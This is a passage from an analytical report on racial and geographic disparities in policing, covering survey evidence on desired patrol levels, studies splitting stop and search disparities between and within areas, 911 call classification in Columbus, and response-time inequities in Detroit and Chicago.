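National surveys also suggest that most people want police nearby. In the summer of 2020, soon after a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd, Gallup asked Americans whether they wanted police to spend more time in their area, less time or the same amount. Among Black Americans, 61 per cent chose the same amount, 20 per cent more and 19 per cent less. The figures for white Americans were 71, 17 and 12 per cent. Hispanic Americans were the most likely to want more (24 per cent), and Asian Americans the most likely to want less (28 per cent).

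Support for patrol varied with how often people already saw police. Among Black Americans who often saw police in their neighbourhood, 34 per cent wanted less police time and 10 per cent wanted more. Among those who rarely or never did, 8 per cent wanted less and 25 per cent wanted more. Of those who said police had treated them without courtesy or respect in the past year, 45 per cent wanted less police time, compared with 13 per cent of those who felt respected. Contact with police alone made almost no difference.

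When Gallup (2023) repeated the question to US adults in October 2021, 23 per cent wanted more police time, up from 19 per cent, and 12 per cent wanted less. About a third of both Black and white adults said they often saw police, compared with 32 per cent of Black adults and 22 per cent of white adults in 2020.

Balcarová, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Black Americans' Support for the Police*, tested whether people want more patrol because they assume that crime is rising or that reform is coming. They randomly told some of their 1,100 respondents that crime was rising or falling and that reforms were or were not on the way. Black respondents' preferences hardly changed, while those of other respondents changed somewhat more. Dolan (2024), in *Black Americans show robust support for maintaining or increasing police presence*, reports that overall, 85 per cent of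 Black and 93 per cent of white respondents wanted at least the current amount of patrol. People who feared police wanted less patrol, while older people and those who feared crime tended to want more.

Views of police have improved since then, though a racial gap remains. Gallup's *Racial Divide on Policing Narrows 5 Years After Floyd Death* reports that confidence in local police among Black adults rose from 55 per cent in 2022 to 64 per cent in 2024, when it was 77 per cent among white adults. Black adults were also less likely to think local police treated people like them fairly (67 per cent, compared with 90 per cent of white adults). In June 2026, when Gallup (2026) asked about the police as an institution, 45 per cent of all adults expressed a great deal or quite a lot of confidence.

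These results make it hard to defend treating patrol purely as a burden, but do not justify treating it purely as a service. Someone who wants police to spend more time nearby may be thinking of a passing patrol car, not of officers searching a relative. National samples also include few residents of the most intense crime hot spots. The published results do not compare income groups, so the requests from District B's residents are better evidence of what people in poor neighbourhoods want.

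### One officer-hour with two signs

The same hour of police presence can protect one resident and lead to a stop of another, so a single equity score that combines these effects can hide both. Suppose two areas, East and West, have 10,000 residents each. Most of East's residents are Black, and most of West's are white.

| Each week | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol hours | 150 | 100 |
| Stops | 90 | 20 |
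| Average response to less urgent calls | 40 minutes | 25 minutes |

East gets 50 per cent more patrol and 4.5 times as many stops, and its waits are 15 minutes longer. A city might combine the first two figures by counting each patrol hour as a benefit and subtracting something for each stop. If a stop cancels half an hour of patrol, East scores 105 and West 90, so East looks better off. If a stop cancels a full hour, East scores 60 and West 80. At about 43 minutes per stop, the two areas score the same, and the city could report perfect equity without any change to the figures in the table.

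If East's commander moves 30 hours a week from patrol to answering calls and officers still make 0.6 stops per patrol hour, stops fall from 90 to 72. The average response time for less urgent calls might fall to 30 minutes. East then does worse on patrol time but better on stops and response time. If each stop cancels half an hour of patrol, East's combined score falls from 105 to 84, below West's 90. The city would conclude that East had become the disadvantaged area, even though police now arrive sooner and stop fewer people there.

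A department should therefore report patrol minutes, stops, response times and stops per patrol hour separately for each group. Here, the number of stops per patrol hour is three times as high in East as in West. If East's officers made stops at West's rate, they could patrol for the original 150 hours and make 30 stops instead of 90. This is close to what District B's residents requested. A score based on patrol time alone would show no change.

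Planners who need a single objective for an optimization model can treat the other scores as limits, as in Wheeler's program. For example, a model could keep response times as short as possible while meeting a minimum for each area's patrol and a maximum for each group's stops. Residents could debate where to set both limits.

### Evidence that could settle the sign

Part of the disagreement is factual, and researchers could resolve it by measuring, in the same places, how much extra patrol reduces victimization, how many people officers stop, and how officers treat them. No study described so far measured all three. Neither the Los Angeles trial nor the Pittsburgh trial reported stops, and Chalfin and colleagues note that the United States collects no national data on police use of force.

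A trial could rotate extra patrols between areas, as in Pittsburgh, while officers recorded every stop and the race of the person stopped. Researchers would also have to survey residents about crimes against them, since patrols might change how often people report crime. Counting complaints would help, but complaints can fall because people find it difficult to complain or think that nobody will act. Gordon raises this possibility about River City, where the chief cited a steep fall in complaints as evidence that residents accepted the stops. Asking people who had been stopped how officers treated them would be more reliable than counting complaints.

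Surveying the same people about victimization, stops and complaints would be better still. Area totals might show fewer robberies and more stops without showing that older residents got most of the protection while young men faced most of the stops. A comparison by race would not show this either if both groups were Black.

Both sides could call extra patrol a service if it reduced victimization without adding stops, and neither would have much reason to defend it if it only added stops. If it reduced victimization but also added stops, the city would still have to decide how many more stops it would accept to prevent one robbery, and residents of the patrolled area have the strongest claim to a say in that decision.

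## How much racial disparity in patrol lies between areas and how much within them

The more of a city's racial disparity lies within areas, the more a location-based measure misses. Splitting the disparity exactly into between-area and within-area parts would require the race and location of everyone police stopped and everyone they could have stopped. Researchers rarely have both sets of data, so they have measured different parts of the disparity.

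### Where officers spend their time

Few departments publish where officers go during a shift. Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, worked this out from commercial location data for 2017. They assumed that a phone belonged to a police employee if it appeared in a police station on at least five days in a month. They then looked for phones that travelled from home to a station, around the city, back to the station and home again, which gave them 9,833 patrol officers in 21 large American cities. For each census block group, an area of about 1,000 residents, they added up officers' time over ten months, excluding travel above 50 miles an hour.

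Within the same city, officers spent 5.3 per cent more time in a block group for every ten-percentage-point increase in its share of Black residents, and 4.1 per cent more for the same increase in its share of Hispanic residents. Adjusting for population, education, income, homicides and the census return rate, a sign of civic engagement, reduced these differences to 3.4 and 2.7 per cent. That leaves about 65 per cent of the Black disparity and 67 per cent of the Hispanic disparity unexplained. The same factors fully explained the extra time in Asian neighbourhoods.

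The unexplained part of the disparity lies entirely between areas, not within them. Police spent more time in neighbourhoods with more Black residents than in otherwise similar neighbourhoods with fewer. A location-based equity measure would capture that difference. The phone data cannot show whether officers treated Black and white people differently once they arrived.

The unexplained part may also be justified. Homicide was the only crime in the adjustment, and most block groups have none in a given year, so burglaries or 911 calls might explain some of the rest. The phone data also does not separate patrol from answering calls, but patrol car records can. *Using automated vehicle locator data to classify discretionary police patrol* uses such records to separate the two for 5,878 street segments in Manchester, New Hampshire. On 55 per cent of the segments, officers were free to choose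 how to spend about half their time.

The results for income are less clear-cut than those for race. With the other factors held constant, officers spent about 4 per cent less time in a block group for each extra $10,000 of median household income, but 11 per cent more for every ten-point increase in the share of college graduates. Richer neighbourhoods usually have more graduates, so these effects partly offset each other.

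Cities also differed widely. In a February 2023 manuscript of the study, Chen and colleagues found little difference in police time between Boston's most Black and most white neighbourhoods, but a difference of more than 100 hours in Charlotte. Socioeconomic conditions explained almost all of Charlotte's gap. Austin's gap was smaller, but adding race to the model there increased the explained variation by 27 per cent.

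Six of the cities publish the locations of arrests. After adjusting for neighbourhood characteristics, Chen and colleagues attribute 55 to 57 per cent of the extra arrests in Black neighbourhoods to the extra time police spent there, and the rest to more arrests per hour. This split depends heavily on the adjustment, since the same calculation with the manuscript's unadjusted figures gives only about 36 per cent for police time. Arrests per hour also compares neighbourhoods, so it would be higher in Black neighbourhoods if officers arrested everyone there more readily, even if they treated neighbours of different races alike.

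### The few places with most of the arrests

Neil and MacDonald (2022), in *Where Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Policing Come From*, studied arrests by block group in New York, Los Angeles, Chicago, Washington, Tucson and Colorado Springs, mostly from 2014 to 2019. They estimated each racial group's citywide arrest rate with and without the 5 per cent of block groups that had the most recorded crime. Leaving out those block groups reduced the gap between the Black arrest rate and the combined rate for white people and others by about 20 per cent in Washington and Tucson, and by about 40 per cent in Los Angeles and New York.

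In New York, the arrest rate for Black people over the whole period fell from 0.51 arrests per resident to 0.30. The gap between their rate and that of white people and others fell from 0.40 to 0.23, so the latter group's rate fell from about 0.11 to 0.07. Black people were arrested about 4.6 times as often as that group before the change and 4.3 times as often after it. The gap shrank much more than the ratio because the high-crime places accounted for similar shares of every group's arrests.

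These figures show where arrests happened, but not how much of the gap lies between areas and how much within them. If police arrest 80 Black people and 20 white people in one block group, it adds 60 to the citywide difference in arrests, whatever the racial makeup of the people on its streets. If 80 per cent of those people are Black and the rest are white, officers there arrest both groups at the same rate. If half are Black and half are white, officers arrest Black people at four times the white rate.

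Neil and MacDonald argue that the concentration of arrests limits how much reforms such as implicit bias training and body cameras can reduce citywide disparities. This is a good reason to expect little from such reforms in areas with few arrests, but a weaker one in arrest hot spots, where officers' choices about whom to arrest could account for much of the disparity.

### Stops within the same precinct

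New York officers record the precinct of each stop and the race of the person stopped, as they perceive it. *An Analysis of the New York City Police Department's "Stop-and-Frisk" Policy* (Gelman, Fagan and Kiss, 2007) covers 125,000 pedestrian stops from January 1998 to March 1999. Black people made up 51 per cent of those stopped and 26 per cent of the population. This gap could arise even if officers treated everyone in a precinct alike, provided they made more stops in precincts where many Black people lived.

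To test that explanation, the researchers modelled the expected number of stops of group *e* in precinct *p* as

$$\frac{15}{12}\, n_{ep}\, e^{\mu + \alpha_e + \beta_p + \varepsilon_{ep}}$$

Here $n_{ep}$ is the number of arrests of group $e$ in precinct $p$ in 1997, and the fraction scales this number up to the study's 15 months. The researchers used these arrests to approximate how much crime each group committed. The term $\mu$ sets the overall level of stops, and $\varepsilon_{ep}$ allows for other variation. The precinct effect $\beta_p$ raises or lowers stops of every group in the precinct by the same proportion. Heavy policing of a whole precinct therefore does not affect $\alpha_e$, which compares how often police stop each group after adjusting for past arrests.

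Relative to each group's past arrests, police stopped Black people for suspected violent crimes 2.5 times as often as white people, and Hispanic people 1.9 times as often. For weapons offences, the ratios were 1.8 for Black people and 1.6 for Hispanic people. For property and drug crimes, the differences were mostly small, and police sometimes stopped white people at a higher rate. The estimates for violent crime imply a Black–white ratio of 2.5 in precincts where less than 10 per cent of residents were Black, 2.3 where 10 to 40 per cent were, and 2.7 where more than 40 per cent were. Comparing total stops by precinct would not have shown these gaps.

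But a New York precinct has roughly 100,000 residents, so places within it can differ considerably. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* points out that an officer who associates minorities with crime may spend more time at buildings or blocks where more minorities live. The resulting disparity would be between blocks in the same precinct.

From 2018 to 2020, 62 per cent of New York's recorded stops began with a 911 call, according to *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (2024). Part of the racial gap in stops within a precinct may therefore reflect whom callers reported rather than whom officers chose to stop.

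Recent figures also suggest disparity both between and within areas. Since July 2024, New York's police have had to report even low-level encounters in which people are legally free to walk away. The Legal Defense Fund's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data from the How Many Stops Act* (2026) found more encounters in precincts with more Black residents, but wider gaps between Black and white people in precincts with more white residents. Counting only residents would exaggerate these gaps if many Black people work or shop in precincts where few of them live. The organization campaigned for the reporting law, and the data depend on officers reporting their own encounters.

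Campaign Zero's *Contact Cards in Cincinnati* reports that Cincinnati police stopped Black people 3.4 times as often as white people in 2025. The advocacy group found disparities in every neighbourhood and concluded that local crime rates did not explain them.

### Weapons stops and public housing

In *Precinct or Prejudice*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) measured how often New York officers found a weapon when they stopped someone on suspicion of carrying one. This hit rate can be calculated without counting the people police could have stopped, and a low rate suggests that officers were stopping people on weak evidence. In 2011 and 2012, officers found a weapon on 11 per cent of the white people, 3.6 per cent of the Hispanic people and 2.5 per cent of the Black people they stopped for this reason.

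The white hit rate was about 4.5 times the Black rate across the city. The researchers then compared stops within each precinct, separating public housing, public transport and other locations. The average ratio fell to 2.0. Ratios multiply, so logarithms give a reasonable way to divide the gap:

$$\frac{\ln 2.0}{\ln 4.5} \approx 0.46$$

By this rough calculation, location accounts for 54 per cent of the gap and 46 per cent remains within locations.

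Some of the remainder could have other causes, such as the time of day or the age of the people stopped. The researchers trained a statistical model on 301,513 earlier stops, using these facts, the person's build, the officer's stated reasons and many others. They estimated that officers would have found weapons on 3.8 per cent of the Black people they stopped, rather than the actual 2.5 per cent, if those people had been white and everything else on record had been the same. This remaining difference is about 28 per cent of the original gap measured by ratios, or 15 per cent measured in percentage points.

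Officers found weapons on 1 per cent of the 42,941 Black people they stopped in public housing. The model predicts that this rate would have been 1.3 per cent if the same people had been white, and 2 per cent if they had instead been stopped on the street in the same precinct. Officers thus seem to have required less evidence to stop people in public housing than on the street, and less to stop Black people than white people, with place having the larger effect.

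Whether this counts as disparity within areas depends on how the analyst draws the areas. If most people stopped in a precinct's housing projects were Black and most people stopped elsewhere in the precinct were white, the lower standard in public housing would look like a racial disparity within the precinct unless the analyst treated the projects as a separate area.

Hit rates can also mislead, because they can differ between groups even when officers apply the same standard to everyone. Suppose officers stop anyone with at least a 5 per cent chance of carrying a weapon. Half the white people they stop have a 5 per cent chance and half have a 15 per cent chance, while all the Black people they stop have a 5 per cent chance. The hit rate is then 10 per cent for white people and 5 per cent for Black people. Goel and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing people in similar situations,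 but they cannot adjust for signs that officers noticed but did not record. Officers may also write down standard reasons to justify a stop.

Location explained less of the racial disparity in frisks by New York officers. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) compares stopped people with similar estimated risks of carrying a weapon. On a scale where 1 means no disparity with white people, adjusting for precinct and type of location reduced the disparity from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic people and left it at about 2.0 for Black people.

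### Over-patrolling and over-searching in the West Midlands

In *Officer bias, over-patrolling, and ethnic disparities in stop and search*, Vomfell and Stewart (2021) made the most direct attempt to separate the effects of deployment from those of officers' choices. They combined 36,028 searches by 1,194 officers in England's West Midlands with patrol data from 2014 to 2018. For each officer, they estimated the ethnic mix of residents where the officer patrolled, giving more weight to the small census areas the officer visited most.

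They then wrote the over-searching of a group as a product of three ratios:

$$\frac{\text{force search share}}{\text{population share}} = \frac{\text{officer search share}}{\text{officer patrol share}} \times \frac{\text{officer patrol share}}{\text{population share}} \times \frac{\text{force search share}}{\text{officer search share}}$$

The first ratio on the right measures how far an officer over-searches the group compared with the residents of the places they patrol. The second measures over-patrolling, or how far those places differ from the force's whole area. The third corrects for differences between individual officers and the force as a whole. The table gives figures for the median officer. The last figure for Black people is the value that makes the product match.

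| Group | Overall over-searching | Officer over-searching | Over-patrolling | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 1.26 | 1.01 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| Black | 2.79 | 1.78 | 1.37 | 1.14 |

If the force had patrolled areas with the same ethnic mix as its whole territory and nothing else had changed, the Black share of searches would still have been about twice the Black share of the population (2.79 ÷ 1.37). The same change would have removed most of the disparity for Asian people. A location-based measure would therefore have captured the disparity fairly well for Asian people but poorly for Black people.

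Officers also varied around the median of 1.01 for Asian people. Roughly half searched Asian people more than expected given who lived in their patrol areas, and half searched them less, whereas nearly all officers over-searched Black people.

Even so, the figure for officer over-searching can mix disparity between areas with disparity within them. Suppose an officer spends half of each shift in an area where 10 per cent of residents are Black and half where 50 per cent are. The average Black share across the officer's patrol is 30 per cent. If the officer makes every search in the second area and half the people searched are Black, officer over-searching is 50/30, or 1.67, although the searches match that area's residents exactly. The disparity comes entirely from where the officer searches. Vomfell and Stewart caution that over-searching is not proof of discrimination.

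### Which population to compare stops with

Any claim that police stop too many members of a group requires a benchmark, the population that analysts would expect the people stopped to resemble. The same stops can appear to show a large disparity or none, depending on the benchmark. Suppose Black people make up 50 per cent of those stopped in a city-centre precinct, 10 per cent of its residents, 30 per cent of the people on its streets and 50 per cent of those arrested there the year before. Their share of stops is then five times their share of residents, 1.7 times their share of people on the street, and equal to their share of arrests.

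The choice also had large effects in real data. MacDonald's *Race Crime and Police Interaction* cites a study by Fryer in which adjusting for crime and arrest rates across precincts lowered the Black–white ratio of stop rates in New York from 4.23 to 1.43. In the West Midlands, the median officer searched Asian people almost exactly in proportion to their share of residents in patrolled areas, but at 1.56 times their share of the crime suspects the officer dealt with. For Black people, the ratio was higher against residents (1.78) than against suspects (1.41).

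Resident population is the easiest benchmark to obtain, but it leaves out visitors. In some analyses, Gelman and colleagues used census commuting data to adjust the populations of precincts with many daytime workers. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis for non-working hours, and for New York they also left out tourist areas. Their main findings held, so visitors probably do not explain the extra police time in Black neighbourhoods.

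Comparing stops with arrests or suspects tests more directly whether stops follow crime, but police decisions affect both benchmarks. If officers arrest Black people too readily, comparing later stops with past arrests makes the stops look fairer than they are.

Vomfell and Stewart warn that using the people on the street as the benchmark can hide the effect of deployment, although it seems fairer because officers can stop only those who are there. If a force sends its officers mainly to places where many Black people spend time, the racial mix of the people they search will match that of the people around them, and the disparity will seem to disappear. The benchmark can measure disparity within those places, but the force must measure its deployment separately.

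Police and the census may also classify people differently. Gelman and colleagues left out people whom officers recorded as "other", about 4 per cent of stops, because misclassifying even a small share of the larger groups could nearly double that category. The officer's perception matters more for detecting unequal treatment, but a stop rate divides a count based on officers' classifications by a census count based on people's own.

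### Why the answers differ

| Study | Areas and outcome | Evidence on between-area disparity | Evidence on within-area disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Block groups; officers' time | 5.3% more time per ten points of Black residents, about 65% of it unexplained | None |
| Neil and MacDonald | Block groups; arrests per resident | Top 5% by crime account for 20–40% of the Black gap | None |
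| Gelman and colleagues | Precincts; stops compared with past arrests | Removed from the estimate | Violent-crime stops 2.5 times the white rate for Black people, 1.9 for Hispanic people |
| Goel and colleagues | Precincts split by type of location; weapons found | About 54% of the Black–white ratio | About 46%, or 28% after further adjustment |
| Vomfell and Stewart | Places each officer patrolled; searches compared with residents | Factor of 1.37 for Black people, 1.16 for Asian people | Factor of up to 1.78 for Black people, 1.01 for Asian people |

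Much of the difference between studies' findings comes from the outcome they measure. A study of where officers spend their time can detect only differences between places. A search requires an officer to choose a person, which leaves much more room for disparity within an area. Location may matter even less once an officer has stopped someone, as the New York frisk data suggest for Black people.

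Using smaller areas would move some of the disparity from the last column to the one before it. Separating public housing from the street did this in New York, and matching searches to individual streets might do the same in the West Midlands. Location-based measures would be adequate for stops only if the remaining within-area disparity were very small, and neither study suggests that it is for Black people. Comparing areas is the right way to measure disparity in the time officers spend in each neighbourhood, and it misses little.

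The studies in the table also cover different countries, periods and police practices. New York police made far fewer stops after the years Goel and colleagues studied, so their 46 per cent should not be used as an estimate for the city today. None of the five studies splits an income disparity into between-area and within-area parts, because stop and arrest records rarely include a person's income.

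### Designs that can detect disparity within areas

Researchers cannot detect within-area disparity from phone tracking, crime maps or arrest totals alone, however small the areas. They also need the race of each person police contacted and a credible comparison with other people in the same place. A force that already tracks its cars could improve on the West Midlands design by comparing the race of each person searched with the racial makeup of the people likely to be on that street at that hour. Separating out stops that began with 911 calls would show how much of the gap came from officers' own choices.

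Some study designs do not require an estimate of who was on the street. Goel and colleagues describe a study of Oakland traffic stops that compared the racial mix of drivers stopped in daylight with the mix after dark, when officers cannot easily see a driver's race. The two were about the same, which suggested little bias in the decision to stop. This comparison can miss bias if street lighting makes race visible at night, and it does not measure bias in what happens after a stop.

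Another approach compares officers who work in similar places at similar times. It can identify an officer who stops unusually many Black people, but it cannot detect a bias that colleagues share. Vomfell and Stewart note that one such analysis flagged only 15 of 2,756 New York officers, far too few to account for the city's overall disparity.

The best comparison comes from drivers whose behaviour was recorded whether or not police stopped them. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) uses 19.4 million location readings from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. It finds that minority drivers were 24 to 33 per cent more likely to receive a speeding citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed. *New data fill long-standing gaps in the study of policing* (2025), a commentary in *Science*, describes such all-else-equal comparisons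 as elusive in research on police.

Comparing drivers at the same speed on the same road would separate racial disparity within areas from disparity between them, and the readings are frequent enough to make this possible. Comparing drivers by speed alone would not, because state troopers might watch the roads that minority drivers use most. The Becker Friedman Institute cautions that the findings may not apply to other drivers or outside Florida. Pedestrian stops would be harder to study this way, since a phone can record a driver's speed but not whether a pedestrian was behaving suspiciously.

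## What call records show about who waits for police

Researchers have studied patrol and stops much more than dispatch, partly because most call records omit the caller's race. Unequal treatment can begin at any stage between a call and an officer's arrival, and an early decision, such as what priority to give the call, can affect every later one.

Transform911's *Transforming 911 Report* cites a study in which call-takers resolved half of all calls without dispatching anyone, by giving information or referring callers to another service. Response times don't include these calls, so a group's service could look faster than it was if call-takers turned away that group's requests more readily. Service also looks faster for a group whose members call only about urgent incidents.

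### How call-takers classify similar calls

The most direct test of racial disparity in how calls are classified comes from Columbus, Ohio. *Coding Bias* (Pandey, 2024), presented at the American Economic Association's 2025 meeting, compared calls that described similar situations involving people of different races. Columbus call-takers are supposed to note a person's race when a call involves a weapon, and they often use shorthand such as "mb" for a Black man. The notes give the race of the person the call is about, who is often not the caller.

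Pandey began with 5.4 million records from 2015 to 2023 and narrowed them to about 159,000 calls from the public that might have involved a gun. After deleting references to race, Pandey used a language model to turn the call-taker's notes on each call into a list of 768 numbers, so that notes with similar meanings had similar numbers. An algorithm then used these numbers to sort the calls into 275 clusters. One cluster might contain road-rage incidents in which a driver pointed a gun, for example. Within clusters, Pandey compared calls about white people with calls about non-white (including Hispanic) people, adjusting for police precinct and year.

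The table compares the handling of calls about non-white people with that of similar calls about white people. "None clear" means the difference was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Outcome | Domestic conflicts (20,405 calls) | Mental health crises (3,718 calls) | Other calls (134,630 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded "person with a gun" | +9.6 points | +6.2 points | +1.5 or 2 points (Pandey gives both) |
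| Given an urgent priority | +4.2 points | None clear | +1.9 points |
| Wait for a unit | None clear | None clear | 8.9% shorter |
| Travel time | 7.3% shorter | None clear | None clear |
| Officers who responded | None clear | None clear | 7.6% more |
| Arrests | +1.5 points | None clear | None clear |

In domestic conflicts, call-takers and dispatchers used the "person with a gun" code for 28.4 per cent of calls about white people, and they were about a third more likely to use it when the person was non-white.

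The code affects who comes as well as how fast. "Person with a gun" requires a sergeant, a helicopter and at least two officers, one trained to use a rifle or shotgun. "Suicide attempt" requires two officers, one trained in crisis intervention. In mental health crises, calls about non-white people were 9.1 percentage points less likely to get the suicide code, although priorities and waits showed no clear difference. Two people in the same kind of crisis could therefore wait equally long but get very different responses, and response times would not reveal this even if the data included the race of everyone involved.

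Comparing precincts could not have produced these results either, because a precinct with more "person with a gun" codes may have more gun incidents. Pandey could separate the two explanations only by using the race and description in each call. The gap in domestic conflicts was still 8.8 points when Pandey replaced the city's 20 precincts with 102 smaller districts, and 8.6 points after a further adjustment for which employee first handled the call.

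The size of the gap is less certain. Pandey warns that call-takers may describe the same behaviour in more threatening words when the person is non-white. The method would match those calls with more dangerous incidents and so understate the disparity. Call-takers also often left race out, and domestic calls without it were 8.3 percentage points less likely to get the gun code than calls about white people. This suggests that call-takers record race more often when a call sounds dangerous. If they do so more readily for one group, the comparison is distorted.

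Another problem is that Pandey included every call with a gun-related code, even if its notes did not mention a gun, but included calls with other codes only if their notes did. Up to 15 per cent of the gun-coded calls may therefore have lacked a suitable comparison.

### Whether the code changes what officers do

Call-takers can affect how officers see an incident. In *Lights and Sirens*, Gillooly (2022) studied calls about mental health and non-domestic assault at a dispatch centre in southeast Michigan. Calls reached the centre's 31 call-takers almost at random, so those who ranked calls as high priority unusually often were probably not getting more dangerous ones. Gillooly used these differences in ranking to separate the effect of call-takers' judgement from the seriousness of the incident.

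In Michigan, officers were about 42 percentage points more likely to code an incident as high priority at the scene if the call-taker had done so, according to a summary by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024). Some officers may simply have kept the code they were given. The summary does not cover racial differences, a topic for future research, so the results show how a racial disparity in call-takers' coding could carry over to officers' coding, but not that it does.

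The effect in Columbus could be fairly small. If the Michigan estimate applied there, the 4.2-point difference in urgent priority for domestic conflicts would make officers about 1.8 points more likely, on arrival, to treat a call about a non-white person as high priority.

Pandey looked for such an effect by adjusting officers' actions for the code, priority and dispatch time. In domestic conflicts, the difference in travel time shrank only from 7.3 to 6.2 per cent. The difference in arrests was no longer statistically significant, but it had been 1.5 points with a margin of error of about 1.2, so even a small change could have caused this. Pandey calls the evidence suggestive. Pandey found no clear racial difference in the use of force in any of the three kinds of call.

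Individual calls can show how a misunderstanding develops. *How 911 callers and call-takers impact police encounters with the public* (2020) analyses the call that led to the 2009 arrest of Henry Louis Gates Jr., a Black Harvard professor, at his own home. It shows how the call-taker's assessment of risk helped escalate an uncertain report.

Callers' biases can also distort comparisons of what police do after a call. *The Police or the Public?* combines more than 22 million 911 records with over 400,000 police stops. When callers in New York and Seattle reported someone, police were more likely to act if the person was Black or Hispanic than if the person was white. In New Orleans, police were more likely to act if the person was white. One possible reason is that callers there reported minority residents on weaker grounds, so fewer of those reports gave police a reason to act.

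### Waiting for a unit in Detroit

Most evidence on waiting times comes from comparing areas. *What Ya Gonna Do When They (Don’t) Come For You* (Famojuro, 2019) found that Detroit calls from zip codes with larger shares of Black residents spent longer in the dispatch queue. These longer waits alone do not show that police treated equally urgent calls differently, because some areas may produce more low-priority calls.

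Response times vary much more between neighbourhoods for non-urgent calls than for the most urgent ones, so a city that published only its most urgent response times would leave out most of the inequality. Bridge Michigan's *Response times similar for urgent calls* reports that police took about 14.5 minutes to reach the most urgent calls across Detroit. For non-urgent calls, times ranged from 10 minutes in Midtown to over an hour in parts of the northwest and east. When Deadline Detroit combined the top two priorities, the average was under 30 minutes in and around downtown and 44 minutes in the outer neighbourhoods, with some of the slowest responses in the poorest areas.

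Detroit police say that non-urgent callers in high-crime areas wait longer because officers there are busy with shootings and other serious incidents. This explanation is plausible, but the service is still unequal. Someone who reports a minor theft in one of the slowest areas may wait more than six times as long as someone who reports one in Midtown.

Famojuro proposed a dispatch model that minimizes differences in waiting time instead of the total time needed to complete calls. It could have the same drawback as the equity experiment by Repasky and colleagues, because slowing service in the fastest areas also reduces those differences.

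Researchers need to compare calls of the same priority, but doing so can hide bias in how call-takers assign priorities. Suppose groups A and B each make 100 equally serious calls. Call-takers rank 60 of A's calls and 40 of B's as urgent, and police take 10 minutes to reach urgent calls and 40 minutes to reach the rest. A then waits 22 minutes on average and B waits 28. Comparing calls of the same priority would show no gap, although B waits six minutes longer because call-takers ranked fewer of its calls as urgent. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing calls with similar descriptions, as Pandey did.

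### Chicago's lawsuit over response times

In 2011, a neighbourhood association from Austin, on Chicago's West Side, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Illinois sued the city over slow police responses in minority neighbourhoods. According to the ACLU of Illinois, city data released because of the lawsuit showed that police often had no unit to send to a violent offence in neighbourhoods of colour, while white neighbourhoods had enough officers even for non-emergencies.

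A judge dismissed the case in 2012 as a political question that courts could not decide. According to the ACLU of Illinois' *CANA v. City of Chicago*, an appeals court revived it the next year, and the parties settled in October 2021. The city denied the allegations and admitted no liability.

Under the *Release and Settlement Agreement*, Chicago accepted as policy that response times for equally urgent calls should not differ materially across the city. People in mostly minority neighbourhoods should not wait materially longer than people in mostly white ones. The police must also consider the racial makeup of districts when they design a staffing model.

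These commitments compare places and their populations, not individual callers. They address the plaintiffs' complaint well, because everyone in a district waits longer when it has no free cars. But Chicago could meet the commitments even if its police took longer to reach Black callers than white callers in the same district.

The response times that the agreement requires the city to publish also run only from dispatch to arrival, so they leave out the wait for a unit to be dispatched, which is the delay the plaintiffs had complained about. But the agreement requires the city to record when each call came in and whether the district had an officer available, so anyone with the full data could calculate that wait.

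### Missing arrivals and uneven workloads

Chicago police often do not record when they arrive. The city agreed to try to record arrivals for 70 per cent of calls within a year and 80 per cent within three. In 2025 it recorded them for 59.6 per cent, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting Follow up* (2026).

Gaps this large can make response times very uncertain. Suppose 60 per cent of calls have a recorded arrival and police reached 70 per cent of those within ten minutes, which is 42 per cent of all calls. The true share reached within ten minutes could be anywhere from 42 per cent, if police were late to every call without a recorded arrival, to 82 per cent, if they were on time for all of them. A difference in response times between two districts could therefore arise partly because their officers record arrivals differently.

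The police planned to introduce a system in autumn 2026 that would record arrivals automatically. In July, a working group was still deciding how close an officer had to be to count as having arrived. A wider radius would shorten recorded response times even if officers reached callers no sooner.

A staffing study using 2024 calls found a median response time of 11 minutes for Chicago's highest-priority calls. The fastest district was Englewood, at 7.8 minutes, and the slowest was South Chicago, at 18.8. Both districts are on the South Side and have mostly Black or Latino residents, so comparing averages for white and minority districts could hide a large difference between minority districts. The inspector general's report gives no response times by race or income.

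The same study found that workloads varied greatly across districts despite fairly even staffing, according to WTTW News' *Chicago Police Leaders Must Change How Officers Are Deployed in ‘High-Demand’ Areas*. Waits rise steeply as patrol cars become busier. In the simplest queueing model of a single car, with calls that take half an hour on average, callers wait an average of 45 minutes if the car is busy 60 per cent of the time and two hours if it is busy 80 per cent of the time. Sharing the calls among several cars would shorten both waits, but callers in the busier district would still wait much longer.

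The staffing model in the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Workforce Allocation Analysis* adds patrol cars where officers are busiest until no officer has to spend more than 60 per cent of their time answering calls. Moving existing officers would equalize response times fastest, but union agreements may prevent it. WTTW News also expects fierce opposition from officials and wealthier residents in the areas that would lose officers.

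### Gunshot sensors and other emergency calls

New technology can also create work that competes with calls for officers' time. ShotSpotter, sold by SoundThinking, uses microphones to detect gunfire and alert police. Chicago installed it in 12 of its 22 police districts in 2017 and 2018, starting with those that had the most gun violence. These districts were on the South and West Sides. Patel's *The Costs of Technology* describes community concern there about heavy policing of majority Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

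Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, found that gunshot sensors delayed responses to calls unrelated to gunfire. Dispatchers took 22 per cent longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13 per cent later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9 per cent. Districts received the sensors at different times, so the researchers compared the change in response times after a district's sensors went live with changes over the same period in districts without them.

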